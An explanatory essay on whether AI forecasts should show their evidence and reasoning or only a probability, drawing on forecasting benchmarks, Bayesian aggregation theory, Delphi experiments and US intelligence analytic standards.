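# Should AI forecasts show their evidence or only their probability?

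## What can an AI forecast show besides a probability?

An AI forecast is the probability an AI system gives for an event whose outcome nobody yet knows. The system might, for example, give a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. Most such systems run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take a question in ordinary English, search for news and data, and return a probability within minutes. Startups including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic offer these systems, which now do about as well as the best human forecasters on some tests.

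An AI forecast can also show its reasoning and sources. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it produced a probability of 7%, a four-part explanation and citations to 212 sources. According to the explanation, more than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines have failed. The project that hopes to end colds expects no products for five to seven years or more, which leaves little time for trials and approval. People may not bother to use a spray regularly against a mild illness. The country also does not routinely count colds, so a halving would be hard to demonstrate. Preseen's system gave a similar probability of 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5 to 10%, depending on how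 one read an ambiguity in the question. A philanthropist deciding whether to fund the project would want to know that part of the doubt concerns record-keeping rather than medicine, which the probability alone does not show.

### From question to number

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that they built at the investment firm Bridgewater, and its stages are fairly typical. Suppose someone asks it whether the US Federal Reserve will cut its interest rate at its next meeting. (The probabilities in this example are hypothetical.)

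The system first starts several agents, which are separate runs of a language model with access to a search tool. Each agent works independently, issuing a query and using the results to choose its next one. The forecast can therefore show the queries and a list of the sources they returned. That list can matter a lot for a question about interest rates. *Not So Fast*, a July 2026 post by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, recounts a *Financial Times* test of an AI forecaster on Federal Reserve decisions. According to the AI's explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". An investor who already watches those trackers would learn from that line that the AI's number probably adds little.

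Search usually returns more articles than a model can use, so many systems filter the results. The startup Cassi filters for relevance and recency, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Citations normally list only the articles that passed the filter. If a forecast also listed the rejected articles, readers could check whether the filter had removed contrary evidence.

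Each agent then reasons in writing before giving a probability. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it can run to many pages, including false starts. Its structure depends partly on the instructions. Metaculus, a forecasting website that holds tournaments for people and for AI "bots", tells its own bots to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be no and one way it could turn out to be yes, and only then a probability. A developer could publish the whole chain of thought, extract the assumptions the answer depends on (say, that no surprising inflation figure will arrive before the meeting), or have the model write a rationale, a short explanation for the reader. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compared forecasts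 from three AI companies with those of experts and Metaculus users, and printed the AI systems' rationales.

Suppose that five agents forecast the same event at 52%, 61%, 64%, 68% and 75%. Such a spread is normal. Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable, because an agent may miss a key fact, rely too heavily on a wrong base rate (how often similar events happened in the past) or come out differently by chance. The average here is 64%, and plain averages proved hard to beat. When the researchers asked a language model to combine the individual forecasts into one number, it gave outliers too much weight and did substantially worse. They had more success with a supervisor agent that looks for points on which the runs disagree and searches further to resolve them. Publishing the five numbers, or just their range, would take almost no effort and would show how much the answer depended on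 which run was used.

The system's last step is a statistical correction that pushes forecasts away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to it. Where the right answer is 85%, a model may well give 60%. In its simplest form, the correction converts a probability *p* to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies by a constant greater than 1 and converts back. For example, 64% has log odds of 0.575. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.863, which corresponds to 70%.

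The user sees 70%.

### Justification and account of process

None of the five agents concluded that the chance was 70%. If the system now shows a paragraph about falling inflation and a weak labour market, that paragraph cannot fully explain how the system produced the number, because the calculation included an average and a multiplication by 1.5. The paragraph may still make a good case for expecting a cut.

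People use the word "explanation" for both a justification and an account of process, and the two need different tests. A *justification* is a case for the forecast that a reader can check on its merits, regardless of who or what wrote it, or when. If the forecast is that the Federal Reserve will cut rates, the reader can check whether inflation is really falling and whether the Fed has usually cut in such conditions. An *account of process* describes how the system actually produced the number, and the test is whether that description is true. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. If a model copies the market price and then generates an excellent argument for a cut, the user gets a good justification and a false account. The explanation "the market price plus two points" might be a true account, but it would justify nothing beyond what the market's traders already know.

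Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean the match between an AI's stated reasoning and what actually produced its answer. Fluent reasoning can still be unfaithful. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent's conclusion may not follow from the steps written before it. They add that this mismatch is particularly hard to detect in forecasting, where nobody can yet compare the conclusion with the outcome.

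A forecast can show how much each piece of evidence changed the probability if a formula, rather than the language model, does the final calculation. *LEAP* (2026) describes a system in which the model interprets each piece of evidence separately and an explicit probabilistic formula combines the results. In a simple version of this calculation, a starting probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. If one article doubles the odds and a second, unrelated article multiplies them by 1.75, the odds become 7 to 3, or 70%. Each article's contribution is then part of the calculation, whereas an ordinary rationale only describes it afterward. The calculation still doesn't show why the model judged that the first article should double the odds, and *LEAP*'s system starts only after another system has gathered the evidence.

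### Scoring the number

Finding out whether a forecaster is any good requires no explanation of either kind. It takes the numbers, the outcomes and some patience.

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But it can be well calibrated without being informative. About a third of the yes/no questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament ended in yes, so a bot that answered 33% to every one would have had near-perfect calibration without indicating which events were more likely than others.

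Most tests of yes/no forecasts therefore use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the Federal Reserve cuts rates and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Differences between serious forecasters are much smaller than these. In one of Alur and colleagues' experiments, giving the system its best search tool improved its average score from 0.123 to 0.114.

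The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster correctly believes that the chance is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% gives 0.25 and saying 60% gives 0.22, both worse. In general, if the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, though. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get the worse score, 0.49, on an average of three out of every ten forecasts of 70%. A track record needs many questions, and the colds forecast can't be scored until 2040.

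### How accurate AI forecasters are in late 2026

ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems had likely reached parity with them. For the leading system, Cassi's, the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap like the one observed would be quite unsurprising between two equally accurate forecasters. The institute acknowledged that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the comparison rests on a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable over time. Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters have not answered a single question in common. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts,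 but the institute confirmed that there was no overlap. It planned a new round with human forecasters for the fall.

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports scores on ForecastBench's index, where 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the score for answering 50% to every question. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning a little over 61. All of these scores are closer to 50 than to 100.

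Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can see the crowd's existing probability. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than they would have by submitting that probability unchanged. No entry demonstrably beat it once the number of tests is taken into account. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Equal scores on these questions partly reflect equal skill at judging when to keep the crowd's probability.

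Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 ten professionals finished 1.25 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, over 99 questions. That is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 71% chance and a 70% chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the lead was about 20 points, closer to the difference between 85% and 70%. The newest figures, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), show that the lead shrank to 0.26 points in the summer season. Neither the spring nor the summer 2026 lead is statistically significant. The professionals still look better individually, since four of the ten beat every individual bot in summer, but that is down from nine of the ten in spring.

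All this concerns ordinary questions about what will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists other kinds of questions on which AI forecasters are weaker or have not been properly tested. Researchers told Alexander that AI forecasters probably still trail superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Both human and AI forecasters also keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. The track record is therefore thinnest on policy choices and unprecedented events, where users have the least other information to rely on.

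### The case for reasons and the case for a bare number

Forecasters have argued for years over how much to publish with a probability. One side holds that the facts, reasons and models behind a forecast are often more useful than the forecast itself. The facts are the key evidence, with links to primary sources. The models can be very simple. For example, one might list the chances that a bill passes each of three committees, so that a reader can change one figure and see how the answer changes. On this view, tournaments waste most of what good forecasters know. They reward accuracy across 30 or more questions, so hardly anyone has time to write up a single one properly, and executives who receive the resulting percentages ask how to use them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that a decision maker needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or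 less so. De Neufville works with Preseen, and others who argue this way also have AI forecasts to sell, though they may still be right.

One argument for showing only the probability is that reasons take effort to produce and are often unnecessary. Few people who look up tomorrow's weather want to see the atmospheric model. A bare number from a source with a good record is enough to act on. A change in the number shows that opinion has shifted, and a difference between two forecasts shows where an argument would be worth having. If officials ask for reasons because they distrust the forecasts, text from the same AI may not help, since anyone who thinks the numbers are made up will think the same of the reasons.

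This has some merit, but a sceptical reader can check a rationale by opening its links and has nothing to check in a bare "7%". It is unclear whether anyone would open 212 links.

The history of expert prediction offers a stronger argument for showing only the probability. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts and compared them with what happened. The experts did barely better than chance, though they always had reasons for their predictions. Harford writes that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification". A percentage on its own contains no such justification, and once the outcome is known, anyone can score it by calculating how wrong it was.

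Readers can still score a probability that is published with a rationale. The benefits of scoring are therefore a reason to always give a probability, but not to leave out the rationale. Anyone who wants to publish only the probability has to show that rationales are not worth providing or that they do harm, most obviously by leading readers to trust forecasts that have not earned it.

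## What does a bare probability leave out?

A bare probability gives some readers all they need. Suppose a shipping manager hears that dockworkers may strike next month. She can reroute her cargo today for $40,000, or leave it where it is and lose $100,000 if the strike happens. An AI forecaster with a good record puts the chance of a strike at 70%.

Leaving the cargo has an expected cost of 0.7 × $100,000 = $70,000, so she should reroute. She should do the same at any probability above 40%, where the expected cost of leaving the cargo equals the cost of rerouting it. This calculation is valid only if the AI is well calibrated, in which case leaving the cargo would cost about $70,000 on average over many such decisions. Knowing the union's grievances would not change the calculation.

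The calculation works because she trusts the forecaster, has no evidence of her own, has consulted no one else, and must choose today between two options at known prices. Few people who use forecasts are in that position. An investor may have evidence from years of following the Federal Reserve, a ministry can often wait a week before acting, and anyone reading Bright Line Watch sees forecasts from three AI companies.

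### Waiting for more evidence

Suppose that the manager could also wait and reroute on Friday, for $50,000. Whether she should wait depends on where the 70% comes from.

If the dockworkers are voting this week and Thursday's result will settle whether they strike, she should wait. She would have a 70% chance of paying $50,000 on Friday and a 30% chance of paying nothing, so her expected cost would be $35,000, compared with $40,000 if she pays today. But if the vote is already over and the strike depends on talks that will run for weeks, she will know no more on Friday than she does now, and waiting will just add $10,000 to the bill. The AI's forecast is 70% in both cases. In the first case, one line giving the date of the vote would save her $5,000 on average, and she wouldn't need the rest of the explanation.

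A bare probability also doesn't show how far to revise it when news arrives. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) uses a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. The probability of heads on the next toss is then (heads seen + 1) / (tosses seen + 2). Someone who has seen one head and someone who has seen three heads and a tail should both say 2/3, but the next toss should change the first person's estimate more.

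If the coin now lands tails, the person who had seen only one toss should drop from 2/3 to 1/2, while the person who had seen four should drop only to 4/7, or 57%. Someone who had seen 298 tosses, 199 of them heads, would also have started at 2/3 and would barely move. Similarly, a reader who learns something new the day after an AI publishes its forecast needs to know what evidence the forecast rested on. The new fact should count for a lot if that evidence was one news report, but probably not if it was decades of data.

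### Forecasters who agree

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses the same kind of coin to show why it is hard to combine forecasts. Two experts have each seen one toss land heads, and each reports 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw different tosses, there are two heads to count, and the best combined forecast rises to 3/4. The reader sees two reports of 2/3 either way, so no method of combining the two numbers can be right in both cases.

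The missing fact is the *information overlap*, the evidence that both forecasters have used. In real forecasts, the overlap is usually partial. Imagine that two AI systems start from even odds on the dock strike. Both find a union statement that is three times as likely to appear if a strike is coming as if it is not. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio, and each system multiplies its odds by it to update on the statement. Each system also finds evidence that the other misses. One finds an interview in a local newspaper and the other finds a jump in bookings at a rival port, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.

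Each system multiplies 3 by 2, gets odds of 6 to 1, and reports 86%. What should the manager conclude from two reports of 86%?

- If she averages them, she gets 86%, as though the second system had contributed nothing.
- If she treats them as independent, she multiplies 6 by 6, gets odds of 36 to 1, and concludes 97%. This counts the union's statement twice.
- If she knows what each system found, and the three findings bear on the strike independently, she can count each one once. The odds are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, or 92%.

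Lowering the forecast from 97% to 92% raises the implied chance that the dockworkers stay at work from less than 3% to almost 8%. An insurer selling cover that pays out if they stay at work would charge nearly three times as much for it at 92%.

### Extremizing

The correct answer in the strike example, 92%, is more extreme than either forecast. Pushing an average of forecasts further from its starting point is called *extremizing*. The AI forecasting systems in the previous section use a version of it because models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. A separate reason to extremize, which applies even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated, is that forecasters may have different evidence. Averaging in effect assumes that they all have the same evidence, but when their evidence differs it is better to add it up.

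How far to move the average forecast away from 50% depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Going from 86% to 92% raises the log odds from 1.79 to 2.48, so the right multiplier for the two strike forecasts is about 1.39. It would have been 1 if both systems had reached their odds of 6 to 1 from the same evidence, and 2 if their evidence had been entirely separate. For five forecasters with separate evidence, it would have been 5. Neyman notes that doubling the average log odds has worked well on real forecasts. That is a sensible default, but it is a guess about typical overlap, and the overlap on a particular question could be quite different.

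Suppose three AI systems start from even odds and all report 70%. The combined forecast should be 70% if they relied on the same sources, but 93% if they relied on unrelated ones. One might lean towards 70% because they all search the same internet, but a reader who could see each system's sources would not have to guess. Readers would also need to know whether the developers had already extremized the numbers, as in the Federal Reserve example, because extremizing them again to correct for the same caution would overshoot.

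For a long time, extremizing worked in practice but had little theory behind it. Researchers typically assumed that every forecaster was estimating some true probability with small random errors, in which case a plain average would be the right choice. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, thought this implausible because it implies that forecasters apply the same procedure to the same data and differ only through error. In their *partial information* model, forecasters differ because they use different evidence. Even if everyone reads the same articles, one person may use only the economic figures and another only the polls.

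The model treats evidence as a pool of tiny particles, some positive and some negative. The event happens if the whole pool adds up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the total for only part of the pool and reports the probability that follows from it. Suppose two forecasters each see half of the particles and each report 75%. If they see the same half, the combined forecast should stay at 75%. If half of what each one sees is also visible to the other, it should be 86%. If the halves don't overlap, the event is certain, because each forecaster must have seen a positive total to report more than 50%, and the two totals add up to the total for the whole pool.

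So two forecasts of 75% can justify anything from 75% to 100%, depending on a fact that neither number contains. Satopää and colleagues distinguish the forecast someone could make with all the forecasters' evidence from the best one they could make with only the forecasters' numbers. No statistical method applied to the numbers can be expected to match the forecast based on all the evidence. In their coin example, somebody picks a coin from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it has two heads. After seeing one head each, both say 2/3, as in Neyman's example. But if they saw different flips, the right answer is 4/5, whereas it was 3/4 in Neyman's example, because this question is about the type of coin and Neyman's was about the next toss. Anyone combining the forecasts therefore has to know how the evidence bears on the question,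 as well as whether the forecasters used separate evidence.

### Exchanging numbers again and again

In all these cases, each forecaster gives a number only once. If forecasters could reply to each other, they could in theory make up for much of the missing evidence without mentioning it.

In the same 1976 paper as his coin example, Aumann proved a theorem about two people who start with the same probabilities, then receive different evidence and update correctly. If their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal, so the two people "cannot agree to disagree", as Aumann put it. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

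Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how two people could reach agreement by exchanging only probabilities. They take turns stating a probability, and after each statement the listener works out what the speaker might have seen and updates. If one says 70%, hears 40% and still says 69%, the other learns that the evidence for the higher number must be fairly strong. When the possible evidence is finite, this process always ends in agreement, but it can take a long time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting numbers for as many rounds as one likes and then suddenly agree. Each repetition rules out something the speaker might have seen, although neither number changes. Scott Aaronson later proved that two people can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that does not depend on how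 much they know, so even two experts could in principle do so by exchanging a fairly short list of percentages.

But the probability they agree on may be wrong, or at least much less accurate than it could be. Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Someone who sees heads knows only that the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so they say 50%. The other person says 50% for the same reason. Exchanging these probabilities will never change them, but if one person said which side their coin showed, the other would know whether the coins match.

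Something similar can happen in political forecasting. Two parties in a coalition must each choose between the same two candidates for prime minister, and forecasters are asked whether the parties will choose the same one. Two forecasters, each with a good source in a different party, may both say 50%. A reader who sees only those two probabilities would naturally conclude that nobody knows.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If the probabilities are picked at random, then with probability 1 exchanging numbers leads to the same answer as pooling the evidence. A LessWrong review of their paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, explains why with dice. Two people each roll a die in secret and estimate the chance that they rolled the same number. With fair dice, both say 1/6 and learn nothing from each other. But suppose the dice are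 slightly unfair, so that the chances of the six faces run from 16.4% to 17.0% and no two are equal. Someone who says 17.0% then reveals which face they rolled, because only one face has that chance, and the other person knows whether the dice match.

To work backwards from a probability to the speaker's observation, the listener has to know every observation the speaker might have made and the exact probability each would have produced. Most published forecasts are rounded to the nearest whole percentage, which would make nearly all of the six faces look alike. A reader who sees only an AI's forecast of 17% can't tell which article it found.

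*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a more useful condition. It proves that people who agree will be close to the answer they would reach by pooling their evidence, provided that the pieces of evidence are *substitutes*, meaning that learning one piece helps less if you already have the other. Two polls of the same election are normally substitutes. The two coins are the opposite, because seeing one coin alone does not reduce the expected squared error (the measure behind the Brier score), but seeing it after the other coin settles the answer and reduces that error by 0.25.

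This theorem does not apply to Neyman's two experts. Their evidence was of an ordinary kind and they both said 2/3, yet the right answer could still be 3/4. The theorem defines agreement as an average over everything the two people might have seen. Two experts who watch different tosses will often see different results, so they do not agree by that definition, even if they happen to give the same number once. If two AI systems both say 70% on one question, the theorem likewise gives a reader little reason to put confidence in that match.

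Relying on numbers alone also has more basic problems. A published AI forecast is normally a one-way message, but the theorems apply only when people converse and each assumes that the other makes no mistakes in reasoning. Aumann recognized that this assumption was a problem. He noted that people who respect each other often disagree heartily about probabilities, and gave as one explanation that they suspect each other of systematic bias. Readers may well suspect an AI system of it too.

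### What reasons add in theory

Another example from the LessWrong review shows that an explanation can be useful even if it is one word long and makes no argument. A coin lands on one side 90% of the time, but nobody knows which side. It is flipped twice, and two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random. Both see heads, so both put the chance that the coin favours heads at 90%. If they exchange only these numbers, they should move to 94%, which allows for the possibility that they saw the same flip. If they also say which flip they saw, "first" or "second", they should stay at 90% if it was the same flip and move to 99% if it was not.

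*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general model. Experts arrive one at a time and read everything that earlier experts reported. Each expert's belief is a sum of small pieces of evidence, some of which other experts also have. An expert who reports only a probability reveals just the sum, but adding a rationale reveals the pieces, so the next expert can add only the evidence that hasn't been reported yet. The shipping manager did this when she counted the union's statement once and got 92%.

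The model also gives an idea of how much there is to gain. Let τ be the average distance by which one expert's evidence moves the log odds in the right direction, and let ρ be the share of evidence that any two experts have in common. Without rationales, *t* experts together move the log odds by an average of

*t*τ / (1 + (*t* − 1)ρ).

If experts share half of their evidence (ρ = 0.5), two of them achieve 1.33 times as much as one, ten achieve 1.82 times as much, and no crowd of any size can achieve more than twice as much. How much rationales improve on this depends on how quickly later experts run out of new evidence. If they run out as fast as the model allows, the limit is still twice what one expert achieves, but the group approaches it with fewer experts. Five experts reach 1.94 times with rationales, compared with 1.67 times without. If later experts keep bringing new evidence, the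 limit rises, to about 4.1 times under one moderately optimistic setting (0.25 for the parameter that controls this).

Reasons help when forecasters have some but not all of their evidence in common, as most real forecasters do. If experts have no evidence in common, one can add up what each of them has, and if they all have the same evidence, one forecast is as good as fifty. A local journalist and an AI system that has read the national press probably have some evidence in common, so each could learn from the other's reasons. Five runs of the same AI system using the same search tool may have nearly all their evidence in common.

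In the model, a rationale can reveal overlapping evidence only if the reader has other evidence to compare it with. The manager in the opening example had none and needed only the number. The benefit of a rationale comes from its list of evidence and some idea of how much each item counted, not from eloquence. A list of five main sources, each marked as having raised or lowered the probability by a little or a lot, would give an informed reader most of that benefit. It would also be much shorter than a typical AI-written rationale.

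Srinivasan and colleagues assume that people who see only probabilities know how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps on average and can correct for it perfectly. Real readers don't know this, so the assumption favours bare probabilities in the comparison. They also assume that rationales are truthful and complete and that readers absorb them without effort or error, which favours rationales.

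Human experts also need a reason to write rationales. An expert who is paid for improving a group's forecast earns the same for a bare number as for one with two pages of explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues propose that the person collecting the forecasts should commit in advance to ignoring any without a rationale. They show that giving honest numbers with honest rationales is then an equilibrium, meaning that no expert gains by doing anything else. The effort of writing a rationale matters much less for AI systems, as the $8 colds forecast showed.

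### Numbers and reasons in human groups

The theory predicts that people with partly different evidence will forecast better when they exchange reasons as well as numbers. Researchers have tested something close to this since the early days of the Delphi method, a procedure that the RAND Corporation developed for long-term forecasting. Panellists answer a question anonymously, a facilitator sends them a summary of the answers, and they may then revise their own. The summary can contain only statistics or also include the panellists' reasons.

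An early experiment at RAND supports sharing more than numbers. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, had people answer 20 general-knowledge questions and then revise their answers. When people saw a relevant fact as well as the group's median and quartiles, they changed their answers more often, and the revised answers were significantly more accurate than with the statistics alone. Telling people their own percentile in the group was no better than giving them the median and quartiles. However, the experimenters had picked the fact for its relevance, and panellists' own reasons may not contain such a fact.

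Later experiments that used panellists' reasons had weaker results. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Rowe and Wright compared people who received statistics between rounds, people who received reasons and people who received nothing. All three groups became more accurate. Asking people to think again improved their forecasts, so an improvement after reading reasons does not show that the reasons caused it. People who saw reasons were less inclined than the others to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to be in the right direction. In an experiment published in 2011, Fergus Bolger and colleagues also found that adding reasons had little effect.

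The reasons in these studies may have been too thin. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) argue that rich reasoning gives panellists the best clue to the truth, and that facilitators should draw it out and feed it back. Their proposal is based on social psychology, and confirming it would take an experiment with better reasons. The panellists may also have known much the same things. In their review *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe conclude that people are most likely to be right to change their minds after a discussion when the group is diverse and protects minority opinions. This is roughly what we would expect from the overlap model, since the reasons given in a group of similar people mostly repeat what everyone has already counted.

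### When AI forecasters read each other's reasons

Language models allow a better-controlled test of this, because experimenters decide what each model reads. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model first forecast alone. It then read all three forecasts and their reasoning, and was told to criticise the arguments and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

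Some groups had three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and others had three copies of one model. In some groups every model received the same background information, and in others each received a different part of it. Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, averaged over the questions. As with the Brier score, lower is better.

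| Group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, while groups of identical models stayed the same or got slightly worse. Only the improvement among different models with the same information was statistically significant. The typical probability that this group gave to the actual outcome rose from 60.6% to 61.8%. This result is a little fragile because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting for multiple testing, and the usual adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125.

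In theory, models with different information should gain the most from sharing it, but they gained about as much as models with the same information. Schneider and Schramm found that the background information had not made the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate, even when a model received all of it, so pooling it was unlikely to help much. The contrast between different models and copies of one model does fit the theory. Different models learn different things in training and pick different points out of the same text, as Satopää and colleagues' forecasters do, so their information overlaps only in part. Copies of one model probably share most of their knowledge and mistakes, so reading two more versions of their own argument adds little.

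The experiment has a more serious gap for deciding what forecasts should show, which is that no group exchanged only numbers. The gain among different models might have come from reading the reasoning, or just from seeing that two other models disagreed. Rerunning the experiment with a numbers-only group would be inexpensive, and the models it used are already more than a year old.

### Why reasons may add less than expected

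Sharing reasons has improved forecasts only a little, for both people and AI systems, and there are several likely causes besides useless information. One is that forecasters who read each other's arguments stop being independent. Averaging works because forecasters' errors partly cancel. If five forecasters make unrelated errors of similar size, the squared error of their average forecast is a fifth of a single forecaster's, leaving aside any bias they share. If reading each other's arguments leads them to make similar mistakes, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the fraction rises to three-fifths. The evidence they exchange has to be good enough to make up for that loss. This is why Delphi facilitators collect everyone's first forecast before anyone reads anything, as do Schneider and Schramm.

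Information overload is another cause. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reviews research in which people who face too much information fall back on rules of thumb or stop reasoning carefully. In the paper's own forecasting experiment, the number of other opinions people saw affected how likely they were to change their minds, but not how much their forecasts improved. A human reader may miss the evidence that matters, unlike the ideal reader in the model of Srinivasan and colleagues, who would subtract every piece of evidence already known.

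Reasons can also be weak because they contain no evidence. A sentence such as "momentum towards a strike is building" restates the forecast in other words. A reader may still accept a forecast of 70% and then go up to 80% after reading a persuasive paragraph supporting it. That is double counting, because the 70% already includes whatever the paragraph describes. In the strict version of the theory, a forecaster's reasons should never make a reader who fully trusts the number more confident in it, unless the reader has evidence or other forecasts to combine with it.

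Finally, groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows. Bolger and colleagues cite a long line of research, beginning with Stasser and Titus in 1985, in which group members fail to mention what only they know. This is a poor way to combine forecasts, because only the unshared information gives anyone a good reason to change their mind. An AI-written rationale that opens with the best-known facts has the same fault. For informed readers, the colds rationale would be more useful if it started with the missing records rather than the number of viruses.

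## What must intelligence analysts show with a forecast, and why?

Intelligence services have argued for decades about what to include with a probability. Their readers, including presidents and ministers, can usually compare a forecast with the views of other advisers and reports from several agencies. In the United States, the argument led to a written rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which applies across the country's intelligence agencies.

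### How Iraq led to Directive 203

US intelligence agencies failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 2002, they issued a joint estimate of Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded Iraq the next year, and searchers found no such weapons. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to check whether finished reports described the quality of their sources, expressed uncertainty properly, separated intelligence from analysts' assumptions and judgments, and included alternative analyses where appropriate.

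Descriptions of sources mattered because someone who reads only a conclusion cannot give it less weight when its source is doubtful. An example is the informant known as Curve Ball, arguably the most important source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, recount that the only US intelligence official who had met him raised doubts with the CIA about his credibility. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraqi Task Force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said".

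The reply also supports the critics of the reform, several of whom blame policymakers and bureaucracy more than analysts. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence failures, had argued long before that better analytic procedures could improve intelligence only marginally. Other critics complained that the new standards were common sense and that analysts already followed them. The critics who blame policymakers have a point, since a careful note on sources is unlikely to stop a reader who has already decided what to do.

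ODNI issued Directive 203 in 2007 and rewrote it in 2015. An amendment in December 2022 strengthened the role of the ombudsman who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure, and a later one requires annual training. Neither changed what a report must contain. The directive does not appear to have been replaced in 2025 or 2026. As of July 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still included it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still dated it 2015. The federation's list omits the 2022 amendment, so it could also lack another small one, but it would probably include a replacement.

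### What the directive requires of a forecast

The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine "tradecraft standards", and most of them affect forecasts. A report should identify its sources and methods and describe anything that affects their quality, such as the age of the information, the source's access and motives, and the chance of deliberate deception. It should also distinguish underlying information ("Tanks have moved to the border") from assumptions ("The satellite images show the whole force") and judgments ("An invasion is likely"). The analyst must state an assumption if the argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap, and the report should explain what would happen to the judgment if the assumption were wrong.

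Analysts should also assess plausible alternatives, particularly when uncertainty is high or when an improbable event would have large effects. Where appropriate, they should name *indicators*, which are developments that would change the judgment if detected. If the agency has published on the subject before, they should say whether its view has changed and what new information or reasoning led to the current one. They also may not protect themselves by being vague, since ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

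For the probability itself, an analyst must use one of two sets of words:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

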